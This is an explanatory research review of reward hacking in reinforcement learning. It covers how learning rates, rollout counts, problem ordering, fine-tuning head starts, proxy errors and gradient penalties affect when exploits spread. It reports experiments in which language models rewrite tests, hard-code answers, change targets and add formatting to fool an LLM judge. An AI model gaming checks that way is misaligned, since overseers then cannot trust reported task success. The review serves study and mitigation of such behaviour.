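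The exploit's starting share and reward are the same in both versions, but its final share is nearly 100 percent in one and 0.3 percent in the other. The results differ because training can make correct answers more common only if the model sometimes solves the problem. If it never does, only the exploit receives reward, so the exploit takes over however rare it was at first. Real training sets contain both kinds of problem, and a network that learns an exploit on one problem may use it on others.

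### Rarity and chance

The multiplying rule is generous to rare behaviours. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple policy that gives each output a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the outputs have nothing in common, plain gradient training raises the score of output $y$ at a rate proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr).$$

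The factor $\pi(y)$ is the output's own probability, so a rare output is reinforced only weakly even when its reward is high. If we treat the exploit and the honest attempt in the first example as two outputs updated this way, the exploit needs $\alpha t\approx 780$ to reach half of rollouts, instead of 10.6. If the exploit started at 1 percent of rollouts, it would need about 83. Doubling the learning rate still halves the time required, but the starting share matters far more.

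Both calculations use averages, but actual training depends on which rollouts happen to be sampled. If an exploit has a probability of 0.1 percent per rollout, going from 16 rollouts per problem to 64 raises the chance of sampling it from 1.6 to 6.2 percent. If each update covers 16 problems, the chances rise to 23 and 64 percent, so the exploit turns up within a few updates either way. For an exploit with a probability of one in 100,000, the average wait is about 390 updates with 16 rollouts per problem and 98 with 64. The larger batch reduces the number of updates before the exploit appears, but not the number of rollouts, which averages 100,000 in both cases.

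The way an algorithm normalises rewards can also favour rare exploits. GRPO, for example, takes the difference between each attempt's reward and the average for its problem, then divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that a correct answer or an exploit earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. A single exploit among 16 attempts then gets a normalised score of 3.9 if all the other attempts fail, 1.0 if seven of them succeed, and zero if all of them succeed. Training therefore pushes the model towards the exploit most strongly on problems it cannot solve. With 64 attempts and no correct answers, the score is 7.9. After averaging over the group and allowing for how often the exploit appears, the expected push is about twice as strong with 64 attempts as with 16. More attempts per problem can speed up the learning of an exploit even after training has discovered it.

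### Hacking onset in 325 training runs

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied hacking onset in 325 training runs on LeetCode programming exercises. The threshold for onset was hacking in half of the rollouts. The runs trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters using GRPO and produced more than 19 million recorded rollouts. In 305 of the runs, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the model's solution, but did not show that function. The model could write its own version, and a solution that passed this version earned the same reward as a correct one. In the other 20 runs, the model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to example tests in the prompt. The learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00007, and the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 64.

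Some models that hacked more often before training took substantially longer to reach onset than models that hacked less. This fits the simple example, where onset depends on the exploit's lead over honest attempts as well as its initial rate.

With more rollouts per problem, onset came after fewer updates. Deng and colleagues attribute this to earlier discovery of rare exploits, and the normalisation effect could also contribute. But a run with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as much data per update as one with 16, so it reaches onset after fewer total rollouts only if it takes less than a quarter as many updates.

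The order of the problems also affected how soon hacking took over. Training on easier problems first is common, but in these experiments it led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues think this may be because it groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. They designed several alternative orders and chose four that a simulator predicted would delay hacking. In real training runs, hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later on average with these four than with four ordinary orders of the same problems. Accuracy without hacking, measured before that point, was also slightly better.

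The simulator, SimHack, assigns each problem probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and some other outcome. It learns from real runs how outcomes on one problem change the probabilities for the others. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight training recipes on the larger one, with an average error of 11.3 percent. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five more gave an average error of 23.5 percent, even though the two sets differed only by chance. Someone comparing two learning rates with only a few runs each could therefore easily mistake chance for an effect of the learning rate.

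One of the eight recipes used a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.00007. The simulator and the five-run comparison both had an error of exactly zero for this recipe. The five-run error for the other recipes ranged from 9 to 45 percent. Independent runs are unlikely to reach onset at exactly the same step, but Deng and colleagues assign the final training step to any run that never reaches onset, so most or all of the runs with the lower learning rate probably never did. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9 percent for the simulator and 26.9 percent for the five real runs.

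A lower learning rate therefore seems to have kept hacking below half for the length of the run, but it may only have delayed the hacking. The learning rate in these runs shrank along a cosine curve. If it shrank to nearly zero, the learning rates over a whole run at 0.00003 add up to about the same total as those over the first 22 percent of a run at 0.00007. Runs of the larger model averaged 193 steps, so the slower run would have ended about where the faster one was after 43 steps. Hacking that began later than that in the faster runs would not appear in the slower ones, even if both followed the same path. To separate delay from prevention, an experimenter would have to extend the slower runs until their learning rates added up to the same total as those of the faster runs.

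Deng and colleagues also tested the simulator on learning rates it had not seen, and it generally captured how onset moved. The simulator scales each change in behaviour by the learning rate, much as the simple example does. Its success supports the idea that a higher rate mainly speeds up the same process, although the simulated runs did not match the real ones exactly.

### Competition from the honest task

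How quickly a model learns an exploit also depends on how much it can gain by doing the task properly. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by the AI training company Prime Intellect, therefore argues that reward hacking is a problem of training dynamics as well as of how the reward is specified. The company's researchers trained Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on writing tasks and secretly added a reward for using a particular word. Every run used a learning rate of 0.0001 and 128 rollouts per update.

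In the first experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the researchers rewarded a different word in each run. The table compares their results with the two growth rules described earlier. The speed of each rule is set to match the result for the word "forgotten".

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Updates until half the stories used it | Prediction if each update multiplies shares | Prediction if the push also depends on the word's own share |
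|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 29 | 431 |

The multiplying rule works well for the two more common words but is much too fast for the rarer ones. The other rule is too slow for every word whose onset the researchers observed. The starting shares of the rare words are also uncertain. All the reported shares are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" probably appeared only once in the researchers' sample.

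Even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent of stories by the hundredth update. Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are slow to emerge but not impossible, and that no level of rarity makes an exploit safe. The second conclusion goes beyond the experiment. A run of 100 updates sampled 12,800 stories, so "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times even without reinforcement. An exploit with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never have appeared.

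Other runs combined the reward for "silver" with an honest reward for following explicit rules, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. The word spread faster when the honest reward was stuck, because the model's attempts then differed mainly in whether they contained "silver". It reached half of the responses after 38 updates when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any honest reward, which it almost never did, and after 47 when the only rule was one the model already followed. When the honest reward was an average over several rules, the model could keep improving at the honest task, and the word took 58 updates to reach half of the responses with all the rules and 77 with seven of them.

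In one case, adding a rule against the exploit made the model start using "silver" sooner. The researchers forbade any word containing the letter "v", which ruled out "silver" but also many ordinary words. This limited how much reward the model could earn through the intended solution. Once that reward stopped rising, the model could gain more mainly by using "silver".

Very easy tasks led to earlier hacking in this experiment, but *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports less hacking on easier coding problems. Hacking emerged by the end of 60 percent of runs on easier problems and 100 percent on hard ones, and extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little. The difference may come from how the exploits are rewarded. The word "silver" adds a bonus even to a perfect honest answer, so a model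 that has mastered the task can still gain reward by learning to use it. A coding exploit usually replaces a correct solution and earns the same reward, so it adds nothing on a problem that the model can solve. Easier problems can then prevent hacking in some runs, because correct answers become dominant before the exploit does.

Specification is still as important after Prime Intellect's results. No update would have favoured "silver" if the researchers had not rewarded it. The reward determines which exploits training can reinforce, and the rest of the training setup affects how soon they spread.

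### Head starts

Training before reinforcement learning can give an exploit a large head start. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with the puzzle and its answer and one with the test that checks the answer. It can solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test.

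Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then tried fine-tuning models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. All of these solutions passed the test, but about 1.2 percent passed only because o4-mini had cheated when it could not find an answer. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, did so in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at their peak. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, the model almost never cheated during the whole run and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly.

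They also varied the share of cheating solutions while keeping the number of examples at 2,000. With shares of 5, 10 and 20 percent, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters ended at a cheating rate of about 80 percent each time, but it got there sooner with the larger shares, as the simple example predicts. In two Qwen models of the same size, cheating levelled off at 19 and 40 percent with the 5 percent share, but reached 45 to 52 percent with the larger shares. So in those models the head start affected how far cheating spread as well as how soon. A smaller head start may have given honest solutions more time to become common, but the experiment did not test this.

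The head start also influenced which exploit spread. Qwen2.5-7B had seen o4-mini's cheats and almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone and changed the target number instead.

Harder exploits take longer to learn, but they can still displace the intended solution. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer. In one version the prompt contained the answer itself, such as 12. In others it contained a calculation of one to three steps, such as 3×3+3. The model eventually reached a reward close to the maximum of 1 in every version. This took only a few updates when it could copy the answer, and longer with each added step of calculation. Even the hardest hint was probably much easier to work out than the problem, so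 the result may not hold for exploits that take as much skill as the intended solution.

An exploit can also return quickly after training has almost eliminated it. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the model began hacking consistently at around step 164. They define this as the first of two consecutive checks at which the model hacked in at least 25 percent of attempts, so it comes earlier than it would under the threshold of half that Deng and colleagues use. The researchers also questioned the model about sample solutions during training. By step 27 it could often tell whether a solution was correct, by step 47 it could often predict what the faulty tests would accept, and by step 103 it could often explain how to exploit them.

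At about step 180, when the model hacked in 40 percent of attempts, the researchers switched one copy of it to a complete set of tests. Hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty tests, and hacking rose to 25 percent in 22 steps. The model's ability to identify and explain exploits had hardly changed while the complete tests were in use.

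The higher starting rate alone probably does not explain this speed. Hacking grew from 3 to 25 percent in 22 steps. If it had grown at the same rate the first time, the multiplying rule implies that an onset at step 164 would have required a starting share of about seven in a billion. Training would almost certainly not have sampled an exploit that rare, so hacking must have grown more slowly the first time, perhaps because the model had not yet found a reliable exploit or because its honest solutions were still improving. Onset time therefore depends on what a model has already learned as well as on its learning rate.

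In other copies, the researchers closed two of the three known loopholes at step 180. Within 60 steps, the model was using the remaining loophole in 49 to 61 percent of its attempts. It had already learned to look for gaps in the tests, so it did not have to start over.

### Which reward errors help and which do harm

Not every mistake in a proxy gives an exploit an advantage. Shang and colleagues classify mistakes by their effect on learning and find that some help the true objective rise faster. The most harmful kind gives a bad output a higher reward than the best output, which can lead to reward hacking. A bad output with a medium reward can also do harm if the model produces it more often than the best output, because training may spend a long time making it even more common.

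Suppose the best answer has a probability of 1 percent and a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has a probability of 20 percent and a reward of 0.8, and 79 other answers each have a probability of 1 percent and a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The rule that multiplies an answer's advantage by its probability gives the mediocre answer a push of $0.20\times1.42=0.284$ and the best answer a push of $0.01\times1.62=0.016$. The mediocre answer gains so much that the best answer initially becomes rarer, even though its reward is higher. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

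A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1 removes this obstacle, so it leads to the best answer sooner despite being less accurate. A designer who rewards partial success to speed up learning may slow it down. Shang and colleagues tested this by asking a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy, either scheme tended to work.

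An output whose mistaken reward is still below the average generally does not become more common, so the mistake is usually harmless unless that output was the best one. Errors on very rare outputs also have a negligible effect, but only for a limited time. The theorem guarantees this only if the output's starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so doubling the rate halves the number of updates that the guarantee covers. The time limit agrees with the experiment on "Tuesday", where a rare word became common after a long enough run.

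### Learning rate and the final mix

In the simple example, the learning rate affects when hacking takes over but not how the run ends. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, reach equations with the same property for a much broader class of models, assuming that each step is extremely small. They consider a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of those accepted attempts that are hacks. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever

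$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. For example, suppose that the checker accepts half of the attempts and that 10 percent of those are hacks. If the acceptance rate then rises by 1 percentage point, the model becomes less accurate if the hacked share rises by more than about 1.8 points.

Two effects determine whether the share of hacked answers grows. The first is that accepted hacks reinforce themselves, more strongly as they become more common, other things being equal. The second is a side effect of the model learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones. This learning can also favour hacks over correct answers, which makes hacking grow faster, or favour correct answers over hacks, which can stop its growth. The learning rate doesn't alter either effect, so with small enough steps it changes only how fast the share changes.

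An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that this can fail when the steps are larger. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, the hack. Before reinforcement learning, hacks made up about 13 percent of accepted answers. They then trained the network for 400 updates at each of five learning rates, with ten random seeds per rate.

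The researchers first varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer, while keeping the number of wrong answers accepted per problem fixed. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, the hacked share fell to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, it ended at 16 percent on average, though individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent. This happens because the network uses the same parameters for every problem, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When the researchers gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer affected the hacked share.

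These results come from the smallest learning rate that brought the checker's reward to within a thousandth of the best. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer everywhere, that rate was 0.001, and the hacked share ended only 2.8 percentage points above its starting value, which is within the experiment's margin of error. At a rate of 0.003, it ended 60 points higher and rose in all ten runs. The reward at 0.001 was already almost as high as possible, so the extra hacking at 0.003 added almost nothing to it. This is direct evidence that a higher learning rate can change the solution as well as the time needed to reach it. But the faster runs made the same number of updates, so they had more opportunity to drift, and a network with about 100,000 parameters may not behave like a large language model.

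When wrong answers were accepted on only one problem, the results also depended on the learning rate. The three lowest rates reduced hacking in all ten runs, and the two highest increased it in all ten. At those high rates the network became much worse at multiplication, with an accuracy of 27.5 percent at a rate of 0.01, so some of the increase may be due to unstable training more than to successful exploitation.

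## How step size changes which solution is found

In the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen, larger steps led to a solution with more hacking. But in image classification, larger steps have usually led to better solutions, in which the network relies less on misleading features. Whether that benefit extends to reward hacking depends on why larger steps help in image classification.

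### Wide and narrow valleys

A network that learns from labelled examples adjusts its parameters to lower a *loss*, which measures its errors on the training data. We can picture the loss as a landscape and the solutions as the bottoms of valleys, or *minima*. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss along one direction is roughly $\tfrac12 c x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom and $c$ is the curvature, which is large in a narrow valley. The slope is $cx$, so an update with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the distance to

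$$x-\alpha c x=(1-\alpha c)\,x.$$

The distance shrinks only if $\alpha c$ is less than 2. Above that, each update overshoots the bottom and lands higher on the other side.

A loss surface might have a narrow valley with a curvature of 50 and a wide one with a curvature of 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, each update multiplies the network's distance from the bottom by 0.5 in the narrow valley and by 0.95 in the wide one, so the network settles in whichever it enters. At a rate of 0.1, the factors are −4 and 0.5. Updates in the narrow valley now move the network farther from the bottom until it leaves, so it can settle only in the wide one. Training ten times as long at the lower rate would not remove this difference, because the network may already be at the bottom of the narrow valley.

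Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, describe this preference for flat minima as a mechanism that screens out other minima. This screening can be useful. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) reports that work in statistical physics has found that many narrow minima can coexist with a much smaller number of wide, flat ones that perform well on new data. A common intuition is that new examples shift the loss landscape slightly, which changes the loss less at a flat minimum than at a narrow one. Like the guarantees from Hardt and colleagues, this concerns only new examples of the same kind as the training data.

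Increasing the step size helps only up to a point. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) found that networks relied on the sparsest set of input features at about the same initial learning rates that gave the best results on new data. The effect was weaker at both lower and higher rates.

### What a network learns first

Step size can also change the order in which a network learns patterns. Once the network labels an example correctly and confidently, that example has almost no effect on later updates. A pattern learned early can therefore leave little training signal for learning another one in the same examples.

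*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) constructs a dataset where this provably happens. The dataset contains a noisy pattern and a clean one. A simple rule can fit the noisy pattern, but learning it well takes many examples. The clean pattern needs a more complicated rule but few examples. A fifth of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, a fifth contain only the clean one, and the rest contain both.

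With a small learning rate, the network quickly memorises the clean pattern. It then gets every example with both patterns right, so it learns the noisy pattern from only a fifth of the data. With a large learning rate, random variation in the updates at first prevents the network from fitting the complicated rule that the clean pattern requires, so it learns the noisy pattern from four-fifths of the data. When the researchers lower the rate, the network also learns the clean pattern, for which a fifth of the data is enough. Both networks fit the training data, but the one that started with large steps does better on new examples.

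They found something similar after adding a small patch to real photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. A network with a small initial learning rate memorised the patch immediately, while one with a large rate did not learn it until the rate dropped. The first network did worse on photographs without the patch because it had relied on the patch too much early in training.

The network with smaller steps made more progress per update for much of training, however. Li, Wei and Ma compared initial learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The network with the smaller rate was more accurate on both training and new images until the sixtieth pass through the data, when they first lowered the rates. With larger steps, the network's weights bounced around too much to fit the finer patterns. Evidence that a high learning rate helps may therefore be evidence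 that slower learning helps.

*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) describes an experiment on artificial patterns in which 10 percent of the data was noise. With a large initial learning rate, the network memorised less of the noise and learned the complex patterns better. Without the added noise, the large initial rate appeared only to speed up training, and a small constant rate reached about the same accuracy.

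### Larger steps and fewer shortcuts

The patch is an example of a *shortcut*, an easily learned feature that predicts the training labels but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that detect grass instead of cows, or a metal token on an X-ray instead of pneumonia. How easy a feature is to learn depends on the feature itself, the network's design and the training data.

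*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto et al., 2025) directly tests whether the learning rate affects reliance on shortcuts. In one of its datasets, Colored MNIST, the network has to recognise handwritten digits. Each digit has a typical colour, and 97.5 percent of the training images show the digit in that colour. The other 2.5 percent are counterexamples, in which the digit has the typical colour of a different digit. In the test images, colour is unrelated to the digit, so a network that has learned colour instead of shape makes many mistakes.

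The researchers generally kept the learning rate constant during each run and trained until the network classified every training image correctly. They ran at least three random seeds per setting. The table gives the lowest and highest average test accuracy across the learning rates they tried.

| Dataset | Intended feature | Shortcut | Counterexamples in training | Network | Learning rates | Test accuracy |
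|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit's shape | Digit's colour | 2.5% | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68% to 92% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | 2.5% | ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42% to 96% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photographed object | Digit attached to the photograph | 10% | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26% to 48% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Photographed object | Type of image distortion | 10% | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35% to 48% |
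| Parity | Whether a long string has an odd number of ones | The same for a shorter string | 10% | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55% to 86% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, but only up to a point, since the researchers excluded rates at which any seed failed to converge or lost more than 25 percent in test accuracy. For natural images, they trained a larger network, a Swin Transformer, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Accuracy on the group of people for whom the network did worst ranged from 41 to 48 percent, and a higher learning rate helped here too.

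The size of the effect depended on the network. On Colored MNIST, accuracy varied by about 3 points across learning rates for a simple fully connected network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for the larger ResNet50. Comparing small and large networks at a single learning rate could therefore give a misleading idea of how capability affects reliance on shortcuts.

All the networks in these experiments labelled the whole training set correctly, so they scored equally on the proxy. When Barsbey and colleagues continued some runs until the training loss fell below 0.00001, test accuracy barely changed at either low or high learning rates, so the networks with low rates were not simply behind in training. In the coding experiments by Deng and colleagues, by contrast, a lower learning rate may only have delayed hacking past the end of the run.

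The early part of training seems to matter most. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Barsbey and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and reduced it to 0.001 at different points. When they reduced it by update 1,000, the networks had already gained almost all of the benefit of the higher rate. This resembles Li, Wei and Ma's account, in which the initial rate determines what the network learns first, although Barsbey and colleagues propose a different explanation.

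They think large steps help by making the network confidently wrong about the counterexamples. At any learning rate, the network tends to learn the shortcut first. Large steps then make its weights grow quickly, which makes its predictions more extreme. The usual classification loss penalises confident mistakes heavily and confident correct answers hardly at all, so the counterexamples come to dominate the updates.

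A simplified case with two labels shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a network relies entirely on colour, and 25 of every 1,000 training images are counterexamples, in which the colour suggests the wrong label. Let $m$ be the log-odds the network gives to the label that the colour suggests. The loss on an image is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$ when that label is right and $\log(1+e^{m})$ when it is wrong.

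| Network's confidence in the colour | Loss when the colour is right | Loss when the colour is wrong | Counterexamples' share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% ($m=1$) | 0.313 | 1.313 | 10% |
| 95% ($m=3$) | 0.049 | 3.049 | 62% |
| 99.8% ($m=6$) | 0.002 | 6.002 | 98% |

Only one image in 40 contradicts the colour, but when the network is highly confident, these images account for nearly all of the loss. With a large learning rate, the updates they cause are large enough to break up the parts of the network that detect colour. A small learning rate makes these updates smaller, so the network can keep using colour for most images while memorising the exceptions.

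Their measurements support this account but do not prove it. Test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from counterexamples during training, but the learning rate could have caused both without one causing the other. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is far from complete.

Flatness alone does not seem to explain the benefit. On Colored MNIST, a training method designed to find flat minima reached 91 percent accuracy, close to the 92 percent for the best learning rate in the same comparison. On MNIST-CIFAR, however, it reached only 34 percent, against 47 percent for the best learning rate.

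### When nothing contradicts the shortcut

The explanation based on confident mistakes requires counterexamples, meaning training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. All the shortcut datasets that Barsbey and colleagues built included them. They were infrequent, so the training objective only slightly favoured the intended feature, which was always right. Without counterexamples, relying on the shortcut would add no mistakes to the loss, however confident the model was, and large steps would have nothing to amplify.

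*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports an earlier experiment in which a few contradictory examples changed which features a network used. The researchers trained the network on images in which either a low-level or a high-level feature was enough to identify the label. When both were always present and correct, the network relied more on the low-level one. When the researchers added false low-level patterns, it began to use the high-level feature as well. They suggest that two equally good minima exist when both features work, and that training ends in the one it can reach in fewer iterations.

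Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied complete omission in more detail. They trained networks on simple drawings that differed in colour, size, shape and orientation. In the training data, all four features varied together, so any one of them predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on drawings whose features pointed to different labels.

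The networks relied far more on colour than on any other feature. For two of the three types of network, predictions matched the colour nearly 100 percent of the time and each of the other features about a third of the time, as expected by chance with three labels. The third type, ResNet20, also relied mainly on colour but used the other features a little. This reliance on colour held across ten random starting points. In photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity predicted the label equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity, though less exclusively than they had on colour.

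Networks seem to prefer colour because it is simple. Scimeca and colleagues estimated the complexity of each feature by finding the smallest ResNet20 that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough to learn orientation. Theoretical work they cite indicates that many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to find a simple rule. This tendency, called *simplicity bias*, often helps a network generalise, but it does harm when the simple rule is not the one the designers want.

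The loss landscape was also wide and flat around the simple solutions, which were based on colour, while solutions based on orientation lay in narrower, sharper valleys. When the researchers slightly changed the parameters of a network that recognised shape and retrained it on the ambiguous drawings, it shifted towards using colour, and larger changes made it shift further. A network that recognised colour returned to using colour even after large changes. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) also found a surprisingly flat landscape around a solution that relied on shortcuts in images of digits. Without the shortcuts, the landscape was shaped more like a valley.

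If large steps favour wide valleys and the widest valley belongs to the shortcut, a higher learning rate could increase reliance on the shortcut, the opposite of what Barsbey and colleagues found. This is only a prediction, because Scimeca and colleagues did not vary the learning rate. The face photographs would provide a better test than the drawings, because on the drawings networks already relied almost completely on colour, leaving little room for an increase.

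The multiplication experiment is consistent with this prediction, since none of its training examples contradicted the hack. But unstable training could also have caused the result, and nobody measured whether the hacked solutions were flatter.

Many cases of reward hacking are more like complete omission than like Colored MNIST. CoastRunners never penalised the boat for failing to finish the race, so circling could not lead to a mistake that would correct it, however confident the learner became. Sometimes the exploit even receives more reward, as when large traffic networks scored higher by keeping a car stopped on the ramp. A set of software tests that catches one in 40 hard-coded answers would be closer to Colored MNIST, but only loosely, because a reinforcement learner receives a low reward for a failed attempt instead of being shown the right answer.

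### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Flatness may also matter in reinforcement learning, where training climbs towards a high reward instead of descending towards a low loss. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward hacking often takes a language model to a sharp peak in the reward. For example, a judge model might give a wrong answer a high score because of its peculiar formatting. A small change to the formatting would remove the high score, although the answer would be just as wrong.

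Their theoretical argument connects the flatness of a peak to the accuracy of the proxy reward. At a flat peak, the proxy reward stays nearly the same when the policy's parameters change a little, so it should also stay nearly the same when the policy's outputs change a little. They assume that the true reward never changes sharply between similar outputs, so a proxy that gives very different rewards to two very similar outputs must be wrong about at least one of them.

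They express the size of this error through the preferences that the rewards imply. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring output. Suppose that two outputs are close enough that their true rewards can differ by at most 0.5, but the proxy puts them 2 apart. The proxy then implies that 88 percent of people would prefer one of them, when the true figure is at most 62 percent. More generally, if outputs within a distance $\delta$ differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$, the proxy's average error in predicting preferences exceeds the unavoidable error by at least

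$$2\bigl(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\bigr)^2P.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that two outputs from the policy lie within $\delta$ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than $K$, where $K > L\delta$. A flatter peak lowers the upper bound on $P$, so it rules out more of these errors.

To steer training towards flat peaks, Ackermann and colleagues subtract a penalty from the objective and maximise

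$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward, $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The *gradient norm* $\lVert\nabla J\rVert$ measures how steeply the reward changes with the parameters. It is zero at the exact top of any peak, sharp or flat, but training rarely sits exactly at the top. At a distance of 0.1 from a peak with curvature $c$, the squared gradient norm is $0.01c^2$. This is 0.01 for a curvature of 1 and 1 for a curvature of 10, so hovering near the sharper peak costs a hundred times as much.

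The method calculates a second gradient for each update, at a point slightly further along the first gradient. In one experiment, this lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

### Resets and the path of training

Ackermann and colleagues also examined an existing technique called *reference resets*. The usual penalty applies to KL divergence from the starting model. This technique periodically replaces that model with the current policy, so the penalty applies only to movement since the last reset.

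In theory, resetting merely weakens the penalty. If each period reaches its best possible policy, $k$ periods with a penalty of strength $\beta$ lead to

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is also the best policy for a single period with a penalty of $\beta/k$. The researchers compared a run with resets at a strength of 0.3 with a run without resets at 0.06. After 1,200 updates, when the theory predicted roughly equal results, the two had similar proxy rewards. The run with resets nevertheless scored significantly higher on a larger reward model that stood in for the true objective. They conclude that the path of training affects which solution a policy reaches, even when the ideal end points are the same.

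Resets helped most of the models tested. When summarising Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written summary 62 percent of the time with the ordinary penalty and 78 percent with resets. Resets made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already won 82.5 percent of comparisons.

After each reset, the gradient norm rose while the proxy reward climbed quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the solution and the reward model's error all fell. Stopping each period as soon as the proxy reward stopped rising would have missed most of this improvement. In the over-optimisation curves from Gao and colleagues, by comparison, training past the peak lowered the true reward.

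### A judge that the model can fool

The clearest case of reward hacking in these experiments came from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and compared checking the answers with a fixed rule to checking them with a judge. The judge was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters that was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each trained model actually solved.

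| Training | 0.5B model, fixed rule | 1.5B model, fixed rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, training the larger model against the judge almost destroyed its ability to solve the problems. The same model reached 72.9 percent with the fixed rule, so the judge caused the failure. In the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to raise those scores by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

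The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage, but the larger model still did about 8 percentage points worse with the judge than with the fixed rule. The exact differences for the larger model are less certain because its results come from single runs, while the smaller model's are averages of three.

The gradient penalty also helped when the rule checked answers reliably. Correctness was worth up to 2 points and formatting up to 3, and without a penalty the smaller model concentrated too much on formatting. With the gradient penalty, it followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems.

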